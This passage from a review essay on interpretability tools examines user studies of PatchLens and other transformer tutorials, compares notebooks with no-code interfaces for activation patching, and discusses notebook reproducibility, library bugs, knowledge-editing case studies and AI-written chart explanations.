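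The researchers were also testing their own tool. They chose the learning goals with three instructors, two of them co-authors, and then wrote a quiz to match. They included only topics that all three resources covered, which removes the most obvious source of bias. Even so, they had spent more than a year refining the tool, while Alammar and 3Blue1Brown had made their material for other purposes.

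Results on individual questions give some evidence that the interaction itself helped. Tool users had their clearest advantage over blog readers on the question about word-choice settings (p = 0.011), which they could change with sliders. They did comparatively poorly on the feed-forward step, the one topic with no interactive feature. Of the 30 tool users, 26 also named interactivity among the most helpful things. But they gave their highest ratings to the guide, which is mostly text. The experiment supports the tool and guide together, and Cho and colleagues would have had to test the tool without its guide to find out how much each contributed.

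*TransforLearn* (Gao, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had reported a similar advantage in a much smaller study of a visual tutorial that follows a sentence through a translation model. Eight computer science students who were new to transformers used the tool, and another eight used blog tutorials. The tool group gave better answers to seven of eight questions and was faster on several. However, the students could go back to their material while answering, and the blogs had little about the feed-forward step, which was the subject of one question. Part of the difference therefore came from what each group could look up.

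### Did people's understanding of language models get worse?

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the three experiments, with 605 adults in the United States. It covered four topics: language models, fairness, diversity, and how the choices behind a dataset affect an AI system. One group used an interactive article from Google, another read the same content as a PDF, and a third got no tutorial. Each combination of topic and group had about 50 people.

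The article on language models lets readers hide a word in a sentence, see which words a model predicts in its place, and watch the predictions change as they edit the rest of the sentence, but it doesn't show them anything inside the model.

Scores on language models fell between the first test and the second in all three groups, to 66% with the interactive article, 68% with the PDF and 63% with no tutorial, while scores on the other three topics generally rose. The overall change was statistically significant in the two groups with a tutorial (p = 0.01 for both) but not in the group without one (p = 0.11).

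Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive than a topic such as fairness, and that learners may need more support, such as worked examples. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may come from what learners get to see, and that showing a model's internal states might help where editing the input did not.

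Both ideas could explain why people failed to improve, but neither explains why people who had read nothing did worse on a second test taken shortly after the first. A harder second test would explain that drop. People in the language model group first answered questions about an AI system that summarised scientific papers, and later about a lawyer using ChatGPT to draft a legal brief. The order was fixed, so if the lawyer questions were harder, every group's score would fall.

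The fairness results suggest that the tests differed in difficulty. Scores on that topic rose from 39% to 75% among people with no tutorial, more than in the interactive group, where they rose from 47% to 77%. People could hardly have learned that much without a tutorial, so the second fairness test was probably much easier than the first. Giving half the participants the tests in the opposite order would have revealed this. Tiredness is a less likely cause of the fall, because people had more questions to answer the second time on every topic, including fairness, where scores rose.

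The questions were also about which problems might arise in each scenario and which uses of the model would be sensible, which has little to do with how language models work. A reader could learn from the article how context changes a model's predictions and still be no better at advising a lawyer. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't show that people's understanding of the mechanism got worse, or that the topic is hard to teach interactively.

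Everyone studying a given topic took the same tests, so comparing the groups with each other avoids the problem of unequal tests. Across all four topics, after adjusting for first scores, the PDF readers finished about 1 percentage point behind the interactive group, and people with no tutorial finished about 4 points behind it. Neither gap was statistically significant. But on questions about topics that participants hadn't studied, people with no tutorial scored 14 points lower than the interactive group (p = 0.001). The PDF readers were not clearly behind the interactive group on those questions, so the advantage seems to come from having a tutorial, whether or not it is interactive.

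### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer because it was the most widely used tool of its kind. Both tools are interactive and guided, so the experiment mainly compares their content. Transformer Explainer covers the parts of a transformer, while PatchLens follows the course of a single prediction.

The analysis included 61 people, 32 who used PatchLens and 29 who used Transformer Explainer. The quiz had 13 questions with four options each, so someone guessing would get about three right. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users 8.66, a difference of −1.22 with a 95% interval from −2.78 to 0.34.

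The interval covers roughly the true differences that are compatible with the data. It contains zero, so the two tools may teach equally well. It also contains −2.78, which would put PatchLens users behind by a fifth of the test, a gap large enough to matter to a teacher. It rules out, with some confidence, only a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question.

With so few people, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 2.20 questions, so failing to detect a smaller one is not evidence that the tools are equal. To show equality, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, perhaps one question, and then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that distance of zero. Halving the width of this interval would take about four times as many people.

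The estimate also moves around depending on how the researchers calculate it:

| Calculation | PatchLens score minus Transformer Explainer score |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | −1.22 of 13 |
| Without a question whose answers all mention the model's "weights" | −0.91 of 12 |
| Adjusted for two differences between the groups at the start | −1.28 of 13 |
| With six excluded people put back | −0.54 of 13 |

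Transformer Explainer introduces the word "weights", meaning the numbers a model learns in training, but the guided part of PatchLens doesn't, so PatchLens users may have understood the idea behind that question without recognising the term. The Transformer Explainer group also started out more interested in AI.

The gap shrinks by more than half in the last row, where the six people Lincroft and colleagues excluded are put back. Lincroft and colleagues had good reasons to exclude them, since four had resubmitted the first survey with a different AI background until they qualified. Cho and colleagues removed 38 people, so it is even more important there to know which groups the excluded people came from.

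Transformer Explainer does better in every version, even though PatchLens's developers ran the study and wrote the quiz. PatchLens users probably learned no more of what the quiz covered than Transformer Explainer users did, and may have learned less.

But the quiz covered only what both tools could teach, such as whether a model writes one token at a time, what text it has access to, and why it produces confident false statements. None of the 13 questions covered what a logit lens reading means or what a patch can establish. The quiz didn't test understanding of the Colosseum experiment, so the study doesn't show whether PatchLens teaches the two techniques it was built around.

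### What people did with the tools

The groups differed much more in what they typed. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. PatchLens users ran 211 different prompts that weren't among the supplied examples, and Transformer Explainer users ran 27. All but one of those 27 just added words to the sentence that appears when the tool opens.

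Much of this follows from how the tools work. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its guided activity includes repeated invitations for learners to try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a finished example, and nine people never ran anything else. Participants in the study by Cho and colleagues had rated being able to enter their own text as one of the tool's most useful features. People may like having that option without using it unless something prompts them to.

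PatchLens users mostly reused the form of the activity's questions with new content. After the unit about a favourite colour the model has never been told, one person tried the same thing with a favourite pet, then asked for their mother's name, saying they had mentioned it yesterday. Fourteen people invented arithmetic patterns for the model to continue. One switched from numbers to animals, writing "Cats are made up of small mice" and having the model finish a matching sentence about dogs.

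Lincroft and colleagues conclude that a tool can teach people how to ask questions by giving them a form to vary. This is encouraging, because the philosophers in the notebook workshop had struggled to get beyond a single prompt. Changing one part of a question while keeping the rest is the beginning of a controlled experiment. However, we can't tell from a list of prompts whether people predicted the answers or learned anything from the results.

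PatchLens users also reported less mental effort. Their median rating was 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 8 for Transformer Explainer users (p = 0.009). Ten of the 32 PatchLens users gave a rating below 7, compared with two of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The difference remains significant after correcting for testing four measures of people's experience. The other three measures, usability, engagement and how easy the explanations were to follow, also favoured PatchLens, but the results were inconclusive. A median effort rating of 7 is still high, and both tools fell short of the usability benchmark of 68, with PatchLens scoring 59.1.

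### From difficult words to difficult controls

Participants also described in their own words what had helped, what had confused them and what they would improve. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories, and the table gives the share of people in each group who raised each point.

| What people mentioned | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble finding or carrying out an action | 34% | 10% |
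| Trouble working out what the display meant | 38% | 24% |
| Unfamiliar terms, mathematics or assumed knowledge | 9% | 45% |
| Being confused | 6% | 34% |
| Too much information at once | 19% | 31% |
| Poor usability in general | 3% | 28% |
| Liked seeing what the model was doing | 47% | 24% |

Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a shift in difficulty from the subject to the interface. Transformer Explainer users struggled with technical terms, while PatchLens users struggled with the controls. One PatchLens user spent a long time trying to drag cells between prompts and doubted that it had ever worked. The trouble may have been temporary for some, since 19% of PatchLens users said the tool got easier with use, compared with 3% of Transformer Explainer users.

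The drop in complaints about vocabulary is easy to believe, because PatchLens teaches the terms "token" and "next-token prediction" and little other jargon. The rest of the interpretation is less certain. The most common complaint about PatchLens was that people couldn't tell what the rows, layers and cells meant. Lincroft and colleagues count this as a problem with the interface, but someone who doesn't know what a layer is also has trouble understanding the subject. General complaints about usability were also much more common for Transformer Explainer than for PatchLens, which doesn't fit a simple shift from trouble with the subject to trouble with the controls.

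The answers were short, around 15 words each, and the two researchers often disagreed about how to sort them before settling on a final version. Lincroft and colleagues treat the percentages as descriptions of what people chose to write about and make no statistical claims from them. They suggest that the two tools might work well together, since each group's main difficulty was something the other tool handled better. Learners could first learn the parts of a transformer and then intervene on them, though nobody in the study used both tools.

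### Feeling informed and being informed

The studies give several reasons not to evaluate these tools by relying on people's own reports of how much they learned.

In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, the video watchers rated their understanding about as highly as the tool users did, but their quiz average was as low as the blog readers'. One viewer gave a rating of 4 out of 5 but admitted to having forgotten the details by the time of the quiz. Cho and colleagues suspect an illusion of understanding, in which a smooth explanation feels like knowledge because viewers never have to use it. Some viewers may well have understood the video while watching it and soon forgotten the details, but a quiz can't distinguish that from never having understood it.

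In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people rated their own AI literacy higher after using the interactive article on language models (3.77 out of 5, up from 3.56), but their test scores fell. The second test was probably harder, so they may not have known any less than before. Still, the scores gave no support for their increased confidence.

PatchLens users, too, rated themselves slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30, despite getting 57% of the questions right compared with 67%. The difference in ratings is small enough to be chance. To set ratings beside scores, Lincroft and colleagues converted each rating r to a scale from 0 to 1:

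converted rating = (r − 1) / 4

On this scale, PatchLens users overrated themselves by an average of 4.8 percentage points across the nine learning goals, and Transformer Explainer users underrated themselves by an average of 10.5. PatchLens users rated themselves above their scores on six of the nine goals, while Transformer Explainer users did so on one.

This doesn't mean that PatchLens made people overconfident. The conversion assumes that a rating of 3 corresponds to 50% of answers correct, but people may not use the scale that way. If they do, PatchLens users' average rating was closer to their score than the other group's average rating was to theirs. Ratings also varied little from goal to goal, and 15 of the 61 people gave the same rating for all nine, so ratings were bound to exceed scores wherever people scored badly.

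PatchLens users did worst on three goals, two of which were telling a confident answer from a correct one and understanding that a model generates an answer instead of looking it up. People who wrongly believe they understand these points could easily trust a chatbot too much.

In both groups, people who rated themselves higher overall tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. Lincroft and colleagues couldn't establish whether people knew which particular topics they had understood. The overall correlation may not hold elsewhere, since Clerc (2026) found no link between middle-school students' ratings of their own AI skills and their performance.

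### Lasting knowledge, transfer and notebooks

None of the three larger experiments retested people days or weeks later, as Cho and colleagues and Lincroft and colleagues both acknowledge. Retesting matters a lot for knowledge about mechanisms, because learners go back to chat windows that show none of what they saw in the tool. Someone who practises a skill in a chatbot is reminded of it with each use, but nothing in an ordinary reply reminds people that the model made a prediction at every token.

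The experiments also didn't study how participants later used their usual assistants. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a product such as ChatGPT adds instructions, retrieved documents and an interface to the model, so users have to work out which parts of the lesson still apply. They cite conflicting results on whether short courses about AI improve how people use chatbots.

These experiments also tested people's knowledge of facts about models, not their ability to investigate one. A fairer test of PatchLens than a multiple-choice quiz about tokens would have learners plan a patching experiment, predict the result and explain what it would establish.

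Nobody in these experiments worked in a notebook. The closest to a direct comparison is the small Northeastern class study of Workbench, whose participants could already program. People who can't program can use an interface right away, and so far the case for starting them with one rests on that rather than on any measured difference in what they learn.

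## What can a notebook do that an interface cannot, and what does an interface do better?

Suppose someone wants to know where a language model stores a landmark's city. In PatchLens, one drag copies an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt and changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The user gets a result almost at once, but only for one layer, one position and one pair of landmarks. In a notebook, the user must write and debug code before seeing a result, but can then test every layer and position on dozens of pairs.

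### From one drag to 40,000 runs

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has 80 layers, and the Colosseum prompt has ten tokens. With 50 pairs of prompts of this length, a full sweep takes

80 layers × 10 positions × 50 pairs = 40,000 patched runs

plus 100 ordinary runs, one for each prompt. At ten seconds a drag, a person would need about 111 hours. On Llama-3.1-405B, with its 126 layers, the total is 63,000 patched runs.

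A computer can do these runs unattended, and a smaller model needs fewer of them. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the same sweep takes 16,000 patched runs, or 500 batches of 32 prompts.

The program is short when written in outline:

```
keep the pairs where the model answers both prompts correctly

for each pair:
    save all activations from the source prompt
    for each layer and position:
        run the target prompt with that one activation replaced
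        score = (patched - target) / (source - target)

average the scores for each layer and position
repeat with control prompts as the source
list the pairs that differ most from the average
```

The score works as in the John-and-Mary notebook, with 0 for no effect and 1 for a complete switch, but here each term is the logit of the source city minus the logit of the target city. The first line matters because if the model can't give a landmark's location, the experiment can't show where the model stores the answer. The researcher should report how many pairs that line removed.

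A single drag in the interface shows that layer 20 works for the Eiffel Tower. The sweep's averages would show whether layers 10 and 30 work too, and at what depth the useful information moves from the landmark's name to the end of the prompt. Code can also align names of different lengths by their last token, which allows a wider choice of landmarks.

With 50 pairs, the researcher can also put a margin of error on the result. If a patch at one site switched the answer in 45 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar landmarks would be about 79% to 96%. One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any rate. The interval is valid only if the pairs are independent, which they wouldn't be if 20 of them involved Paris. It would also be too high if the researcher picked the best of 800 sites after seeing the results. The researcher can avoid this selection problem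 by choosing the site using half of the pairs and measuring its success rate on the other half.

Some runs in the sweep also serve as controls, because their results are known in advance. The 4,000 runs that patch "The" should all score 0, and the runs that patch the last position after the last layer should all score 1. Any other result means the code has a bug.

Other controls test whether the patch transfers information about the city. The Pantheon is also in Rome, so copying an activation from a prompt about the Pantheon into one about the Colosseum should not change the model's answer. If the answer does change, the patch may be disrupting the model instead of transferring the city.

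The exceptions may be the most interesting results. The Sydney Opera House has its city in its name, so the model could answer correctly from the name alone. If such landmarks behaved differently from the rest, the average would combine results from two mechanisms, and a person who tried three landmarks by hand might miss the second.

A coding agent can now write this loop from a plain description, but someone still has to choose the pairs and controls.

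### Point by point

| | Notebook | No-code interface |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a first look | The user installs packages, loads a model and writes code first. | The user types a prompt and usually sees a result within seconds. |
| Custom metrics | Anything the user can calculate from a run | Mostly what the designers chose to display, such as top tokens and probabilities |
| New methods | The user can try an idea the same day. | Users wait until a developer adds it. |
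| Controls and statistics | The code repeats each control over every prompt and calculates the uncertainty. | The user runs controls one at a time and keeps count by hand. |
| Sharing | The recipient needs the right packages, files and hardware. | The recipient needs only a link, but it depends on the service staying online. |
| Record keeping | The code lists every step, provided that the saved results came from that code. | This varies from a list of past prompts to a full export. |
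| Hidden errors | The user's own mistakes and those in the libraries | The designers' mistakes, which reach every user, and those in the libraries |

An interface is better for a first look because changing a prompt takes seconds, so people can try ideas that will probably fail. They can also drop a bad question before spending a day on code for it.

An interface also makes results easier to share, at least in the short term. Every feature page on Neuronpedia has its own link, and users can collect pages into lists or embed them in other websites. A colleague can open a page and test a different sentence without installing Python.

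An interface also rules out some mistakes. A PatchLens user can't confuse the array dimension for prompts with the one for positions, since the software handles both. But when the software is wrong, as with the early bug in how PatchLens handled trailing spaces, the user has no code to inspect. The developers can fix such a bug for everyone at once, though, while a mistake in a popular notebook stays in every copy.

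### How often do notebooks run again?

A notebook is in principle the better record because it keeps the code next to the results, but many published notebooks don't run on another computer, and those that do may give different results.

The best-known figures come from researchers at UFF, a Brazilian university, and New York University, who tried to run about 864,000 notebooks from GitHub. Only 24% finished without an error, and 4% reproduced the saved results. A post on the Jupyter community's forum, *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, criticizes the study for running cells in the order the author had last run them, rather than restarting the notebook and running it from top to bottom, which is the usual test. The post also questions how strictly the study defined "the same" results. When the researchers later ran notebooks from top to bottom and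 ignored small differences, such as in dates and images, the share that matched rose to 15% at best.

Many notebooks on GitHub are homework or rough work that nobody meant to publish. But *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar, 2025) looked at 42,546 notebooks from more popular projects and found that only 18.5% ran as they were. Most of the others stopped because the computer running them lacked a package (55% of all the notebooks) or a data file (11%).

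Nguyen and colleagues regard most of these failures as repairable and count only 7,387 notebooks, 17% of the total, as fundamentally broken. That is a fair reason not to dismiss four out of five notebooks as useless. But they judged whether a notebook was repairable by its type of error, and the actual repairs often failed. Among notebooks that needed an available public package, the researchers installed it for 3,760 and failed for 13,746. Only about a quarter of the notebooks came with a file listing the packages they needed.

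Even notebooks linked to published papers often can't be reproduced. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) reports an attempt to rerun 15,817 Python notebooks linked to biomedical papers. Only 1,203 ran to the end, of which 879 gave the same results as before and 324 gave different ones. Possible reasons for the differences include changes to the data since publication and cells that the original author had run several times or in another order.

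A problem particular to notebooks is that users can run cells out of order. The program keeps every variable and function in memory until the user restarts it, so someone might define a function, use it further down and then delete the definition. The saved result still looks fine, but the code on the page can no longer produce it.

Nguyen and colleagues found a deep learning tutorial whose notebook was missing the definition of a softmax function that the text said it provided. The saved output was valid, probably because the author's computer still had the function in memory.

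Gaps in a notebook's cell numbers can be a warning. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025), rerunning or removing cells makes the count skip. A gap doesn't prove that the results are wrong, since the missing cell may have done nothing important.

Nguyen and colleagues found undefined names in only 0.9% of notebooks. The true share is probably higher, because a notebook that stops at a missing package never reaches the later cell where an undefined name would cause an error.

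Ordinary scripts also fail on other people's computers. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) describes similar trouble with scripts in R, a statistics language, where common causes included missing libraries and file paths that existed only on the author's machine. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) points out that a result can be reproducible and still incorrect. A patching notebook that always reads the wrong token, for example, will reproduce the same wrong answer.

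None of these studies looked specifically at interpretability notebooks, and none gave a comparable figure for no-code tools. Researchers can rerun thousands of notebooks because people publish them, but hardly anyone publishes a list of the clicks they made in an interface. Even with such a list, the website may have since changed its software or dropped the model. The low figures for notebooks are therefore not evidence that work done in interfaces is easier to reproduce. They do show that publishing code is a weaker guarantee of reproducibility than it sounds, and that authors should restart and rerun a notebook before sharing it.

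### When a convenient tool changes the experiment

Most people who write interpretability code use a library that gives corresponding parts of different models the same names, and the no-code tools use similar software. This saves a great deal of work, but an error in the software can change the experiment without anyone noticing.

*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes two ways to build an interpretability library. TransformerLens originally rewrote each type of model in its own code. Researchers could then use the same commands for GPT-2 and Llama, but the rewritten model might differ slightly from the original. NNsight runs the original code, which avoids this risk, but users have to handle names and formats that differ between models and that other programmers can change.

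One such change came with version 4.54 of Transformers, the Python library from which most researchers load open-weight models. A Llama layer used to return a package of values with the residual stream first, so notebooks picked it out with `output[0]`. In the new version, Llama and Qwen layers return the residual stream alone. The command `output[0]` still works, but it now selects the first prompt. Take a line that is meant to disable one state:

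```python
layer.output[0][:, -1] = 0
```

In the old version, this sets the whole state (8,192 numbers in the 70-billion-parameter Llama) to zero at the last token. In the new version, it sets one number to zero at every token of the first prompt. The program gives no error and the model's answer probably stays the same, so the researcher may conclude that the state doesn't matter.

Dumas wrote nnterp to combine NNsight's use of the original models with consistent names. The command `model.layers_output[5]` gets the same kind of activation from GPT-2, Llama or Gemma, whatever format the original layer returns. When a user loads a model, nnterp runs several tests:

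- Each part of the model returns an array of the expected shape.
- The attention weights add up to 1, if the user has asked for access to them.
- Changing an activation changes the output.
- Skipping a layer doesn't let information flow in a direction the model forbids.

According to Dumas, these tests caught the change in Transformers on the first day. But they are quick checks, and Dumas warns that they can miss subtle bugs. For example, a patch at the wrong layer would still change the output. The nnterp documentation describes a model that loads successfully only as "probably working correctly".

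Since version 3.0, TransformerLens has also kept the original model and added a consistent set of names for its parts. Larson calls any difference between the old rewritten models and the originals "a latent source of bugs". The new version includes tests that compare its outputs with the original model's.

Matching outputs don't guarantee matching activations. One of the default weight adjustments that the migration guide from TransformerLens lists for the old loader, centring the unembedding matrix, shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount c. The probabilities stay the same, because the shift cancels out in the softmax:

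exp(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit doesn't change either, but the "Paris" logit on its own does. Other adjustments change the activations inside the model. A researcher who saves an activation under one setting and inserts it under the other may not be running the experiment they intended, even though both versions of the model give the same answer to every prompt.

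Rounding can also cause small differences. Some models send each token through only a few of many "expert" subnetworks, and a tiny error can change which experts are chosen. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a spread of about 0.002 in the logit errors for one such model, Mixtral. That hardly matters unless two tokens have nearly equal logits.

But it is risky to assume that every small difference is rounding. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* warns developers that small bugs and accumulated rounding errors look the same until someone measures them. It suggests repeating the calculation with more digits of precision, which should nearly eliminate a rounding error but will not remove a bug.

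Interface users depend on these checks but never see them. Neuronpedia runs on interp-engine, which its developers compared with other tools on more than 50 models. They found several incorrect outputs in the other tools, according to Lin. It would help if a no-code page showed which software version produced each result, so that users could tell which old results a later bug report affects.

### Exploring by clicking, testing in code

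Researchers could use an interface for a quick first look and then code for a proper test, as Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) argue in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*. They divide research on knowledge in language models into two phases: exploring a phenomenon on single examples and, if the results look promising, running larger experiments with proper statistics. Their tool is for the first phase.

KnowledgeDebugger extends LM-Debugger, the 2022 program for switching parts of a feed-forward step on and off. It adds seven methods for editing facts in a model's parameters. Applying these methods previously required code. Users set up their edits, drag them into order and watch the logit lens readings change at every layer. The developers, at Heidelberg University, hope the tool will give newcomers a feel for the methods and let experts see how a method behaves before running a larger study. They demonstrate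 it in three case studies on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers.

In the first, the researchers changed the model's answer about where Elon Musk was born. The unedited model continued "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", entered the lens's top ten at layer 39, and "South" reached first place at layer 42. After they edited layer 17 to make the answer "Germany", that word was already in first place at layer 24. They conclude that the model processes the inserted fact differently from a fact learned in training.

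Benz and colleagues report a gap of 15 layers, but they compare the layer where a related word first appears with the layer where another word reaches first place. Using first place for both gives a gap of 18 layers, which slightly strengthens their point. The result still covers only one fact about one person, and the two answers are different words that might emerge at different depths anyway. A useful control would compare "Germany" after the edit with "Germany" for someone born there whose birthplace the model already predicts correctly.

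The second case study looks at edits that wreck the model. The editing method, ROME, changes a weight matrix W in one feed-forward step:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here k is the pattern of activity that the subject, such as "China", produces in that step, v is the output that would give the new answer, and C describes the patterns that ordinary text produces. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edited step returns the new output for that subject. But if the denominator is close to zero, the change to the matrix becomes very large and affects everything else the model does.

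Earlier researchers had reported that this happens when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues tried three new edits:

| Edit | Single-token subject? | Subject comes first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka is located to the south of Australia | No | Yes | The model still works. |
| The capital of Germany is Paris | Yes | No | The model still works. |
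| China is located on the continent of Antarctica | Yes | Yes | Perplexity rises 50-fold. |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a 50-fold rise means the edit ruined the model. The denominator and the size of the change were also outside their usual ranges by a factor of about a thousand. The measurements returned to normal with a corrected version of ROME.

The third case study is about causal tracing, the method that adds noise to a prompt and restores activations to see which ones bring back the answer. Its users hope that it will show which layer to edit. Benz and colleagues traced the same fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, using three phrasings:

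| Prompt | Layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

Three prompts about the Space Needle pointed to layers 18, 14 and 14. In the two that ended with "downtown", the lens also showed "Seattle" at layer 2 or 3. This early reading disappeared when "downtown" came near the start of the prompt, so the model was probably just associating the two words. Someone viewing every layer on screen can easily notice this, but a loop that saves only the final score would not record it.

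### What can so few examples support?

A few examples can disprove a general claim. The three Eiffel Tower prompts are a counterexample to the claim that causal tracing gives one stable layer for each fact, but they don't show how often the layer moves or how far it typically moves. Benz and colleagues report that further examples showed similar variation, though the layers tended to fall in the same region. They say that firm conclusions would need a deeper investigation.

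The three prompts also differ in more than their wording. One is about what the tower is in the middle of, and another could reasonably end in "France" or "Europe". Some of the spread might also come from the random noise. In code, a researcher could take 100 facts with five phrasings each, trace every prompt several times with new noise, and compare the spread across repeats, phrasings and facts. If the results varied as much between phrasings of one fact as between different facts, tracing would be little use for choosing a layer to edit.

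The China example is stronger evidence than its size suggests because a mechanism explains it. The formula shows why a small denominator would cause damage, the denominator was abnormal in the edit that failed, and a fix aimed at this problem brought the measurements back to normal. But Benz and colleagues go too far in concluding that the published results generalise to unseen cases, since they tested only one edit that was expected to fail and two that weren't. This spot check was successful and useful, but it doesn't show how often the rule holds.

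These results also complicate the original question about landmarks. Benz and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Peter Hase and others that the layer identified by causal tracing is largely unrelated to the layer where an edit works best. Benz's first case is consistent with this. Tracing identified layer 7 for Musk's birthplace, but editing that layer and editing the default layer 17 gave similar results. So even a sweep of 40,000 runs would show where copying an activation can change the answer, but not necessarily where the model stores the fact in its parameters.

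The two-phase approach can bias the larger experiment. Someone who clicks through 30 prompts will remember the three that looked striking, and a study built around those three will tend to confirm the pattern. The larger experiment therefore needs new prompts, chosen by a rule set before the researcher sees the results. An interface could help by keeping a list of everything the user tried, including the dull results.

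### The case for each side

The people who build these tools mostly accept some division of labour between notebooks and interfaces, but they stress different things. Lincroft and colleagues argue that a service such as NDIF makes large models easier to run, but people who can't program still can't use it. Replacing code with dragging removes that barrier, while a simpler library would only lower it. They agree that researchers use single prompts mainly to build intuition for later experiments, but a learner may stop after exploring one prompt, so the interface has to be worth using by itself. The post that NDIF shared when Workbench opened goes further, predicting that low-code access will "unlock the next step" in making interpretability useful.

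One argument for code is that it lets researchers run experiments they haven't thought of yet. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NNsight so that people could design their own experiments on very large models without hosting them, and they say it supports a range of research methods. Dumas adds that shared code makes it easier for others to repeat an experiment on different models. Specialists who tested the European service eDIF worried that no-code features would make results harder to reproduce by hiding the details.

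Both arguments are right about the people they describe. A policy worker who wants to see what a patch is gains nothing from a library that supports 50 models, while a researcher who wants to publish a claim about landmarks can't do so with only a point-and-click interface. The choice is harder for a philosopher or linguist who starts with a prompt, finds something promising and then has to learn programming to go any further.

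The poster abstract *NDIF* describes tools for each stage, pairing Workbench with NNsight for low-level experiments and with nnterp for reproducible analyses at scale. The linguist's main concern is how easily an experiment can move from one tool to another.

### Designs that join the two

KnowledgeDebugger can export an experiment as a JSON file with all its settings and its outcome, and another user can import the file and run the experiment again. The developers published the files for their own case studies, so readers can reopen the China edit and change one word. The exported file is a better record than a screenshot, and in some ways better than a notebook with missing cells. Users can add their own metrics, but only by writing code.

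A second design offers the same functions through a web page and a programming interface, as Neuronpedia does for everything on its site. An example from its Python library uploads a direction for "dinosaurs" to layer 20 of a Gemma model, sets its strength to 44 and requests a one-sentence story. The program returns the story and a link that opens the steering experiment on the website. A programmer can therefore prepare an experiment in code and pass it to a colleague who uses only the website.

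Hosted services limit the scale of experiments. Neuronpedia said in an update that one of its programming interfaces accepts at most four prompts per request. At that limit, 100 prompts take 25 requests, which is manageable, but 40,000 prompts would take 10,000. For large jobs, users are better off running the open-source code on their own hardware.

In circuit tracing, a user can instead calculate a graph with the code library and explore it on the website, the arrangement Anthropic described at the launch. Code is well suited to calculating a graph, and an interface is well suited to reading one, which involves a lot of clicking. Lin also offered a notebook, a programming interface and a way to upload graphs made elsewhere.

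Interactive displays can also go inside a notebook. Jupyter can show web content below a cell, so a user could embed a Neuronpedia feature page next to the code that found the feature. With Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), a programmer writes short Python wrappers for a model and a dataset, and LIT provides a visual interface for exploring them. Once the wrappers are written, colleagues can examine the programmer's own model by clicking.

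All of these tools help programmers share work with people who use interfaces. Fewer help people move from an interface to code. The interp-engine website has a small example: users can pick a point on a diagram of a model and copy the code that reads the activation there. PatchLens could similarly offer a few lines of code after each drag, with both prompts, the layer and the positions filled in. A student who had just turned "Rome" into "Paris" could paste the code into a notebook, change the layer number and run the patch again.

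## What changes when an AI explains the results or writes the code?

A student who doesn't program can use a coding agent, which writes and runs code on request, to turn a single PatchLens drag into a full sweep. A student who can't make sense of a graph of their results can ask a language model to describe it. A written explanation helps with the grids and diagrams that confused the philosophers in the notebook workshop.

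### An explanation beside every chart

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, describe a web application that puts an AI-written explanation next to each chart. ELIA runs three analyses on OLMo-2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters:

- **Attribution** scores how much each token of the prompt influenced each token of the answer, and shows the scores as a heatmap.
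- **Function vectors** represent kinds of task, such as naming a country's capital. ELIA averages the final activations from a few example prompts of each kind, then shows which averages are closest to the user's prompt.
- **Circuit tracing** draws a graph of features, as on Neuronpedia.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes the explanations. It accepts images as well as text, so it can work from the charts themselves:

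1. ELIA runs the analysis and draws the chart.
2. It sends Qwen the image and a text summary of the main numbers.
3. Qwen writes an explanation.
4. Qwen gets its own explanation back and lists the factual claims in it.
5. Ordinary code compares the numerical claims with the analysis data. For vaguer claims, such as "early layers handle syntax", Qwen judges whether they are plausible given the data.
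6. The user sees whether each claim passed, along with the evidence.

In total, 628 of 667 claims passed. The pass rate ranged from 86.8% for one heatmap method to 100% for two function vector charts. The heatmap explanations did worst, with about one claim in nine failing. Eidt and Feldhus write at one point that the circuit explanations scored perfectly, but their table lists 11 failures among 308 claims.

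### What the checker can miss

A claim can agree with the data on the screen and still be wrong about the model. In an example about the capital of France, Qwen wrote that the word "of" connected "capital" to "France" and so ensured the answer "Paris". The checker passed this claim because the average score for "of" was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. That score suggests "of" had some influence, but it doesn't show that "of" connected the other two words or that the model would have answered differently without it.

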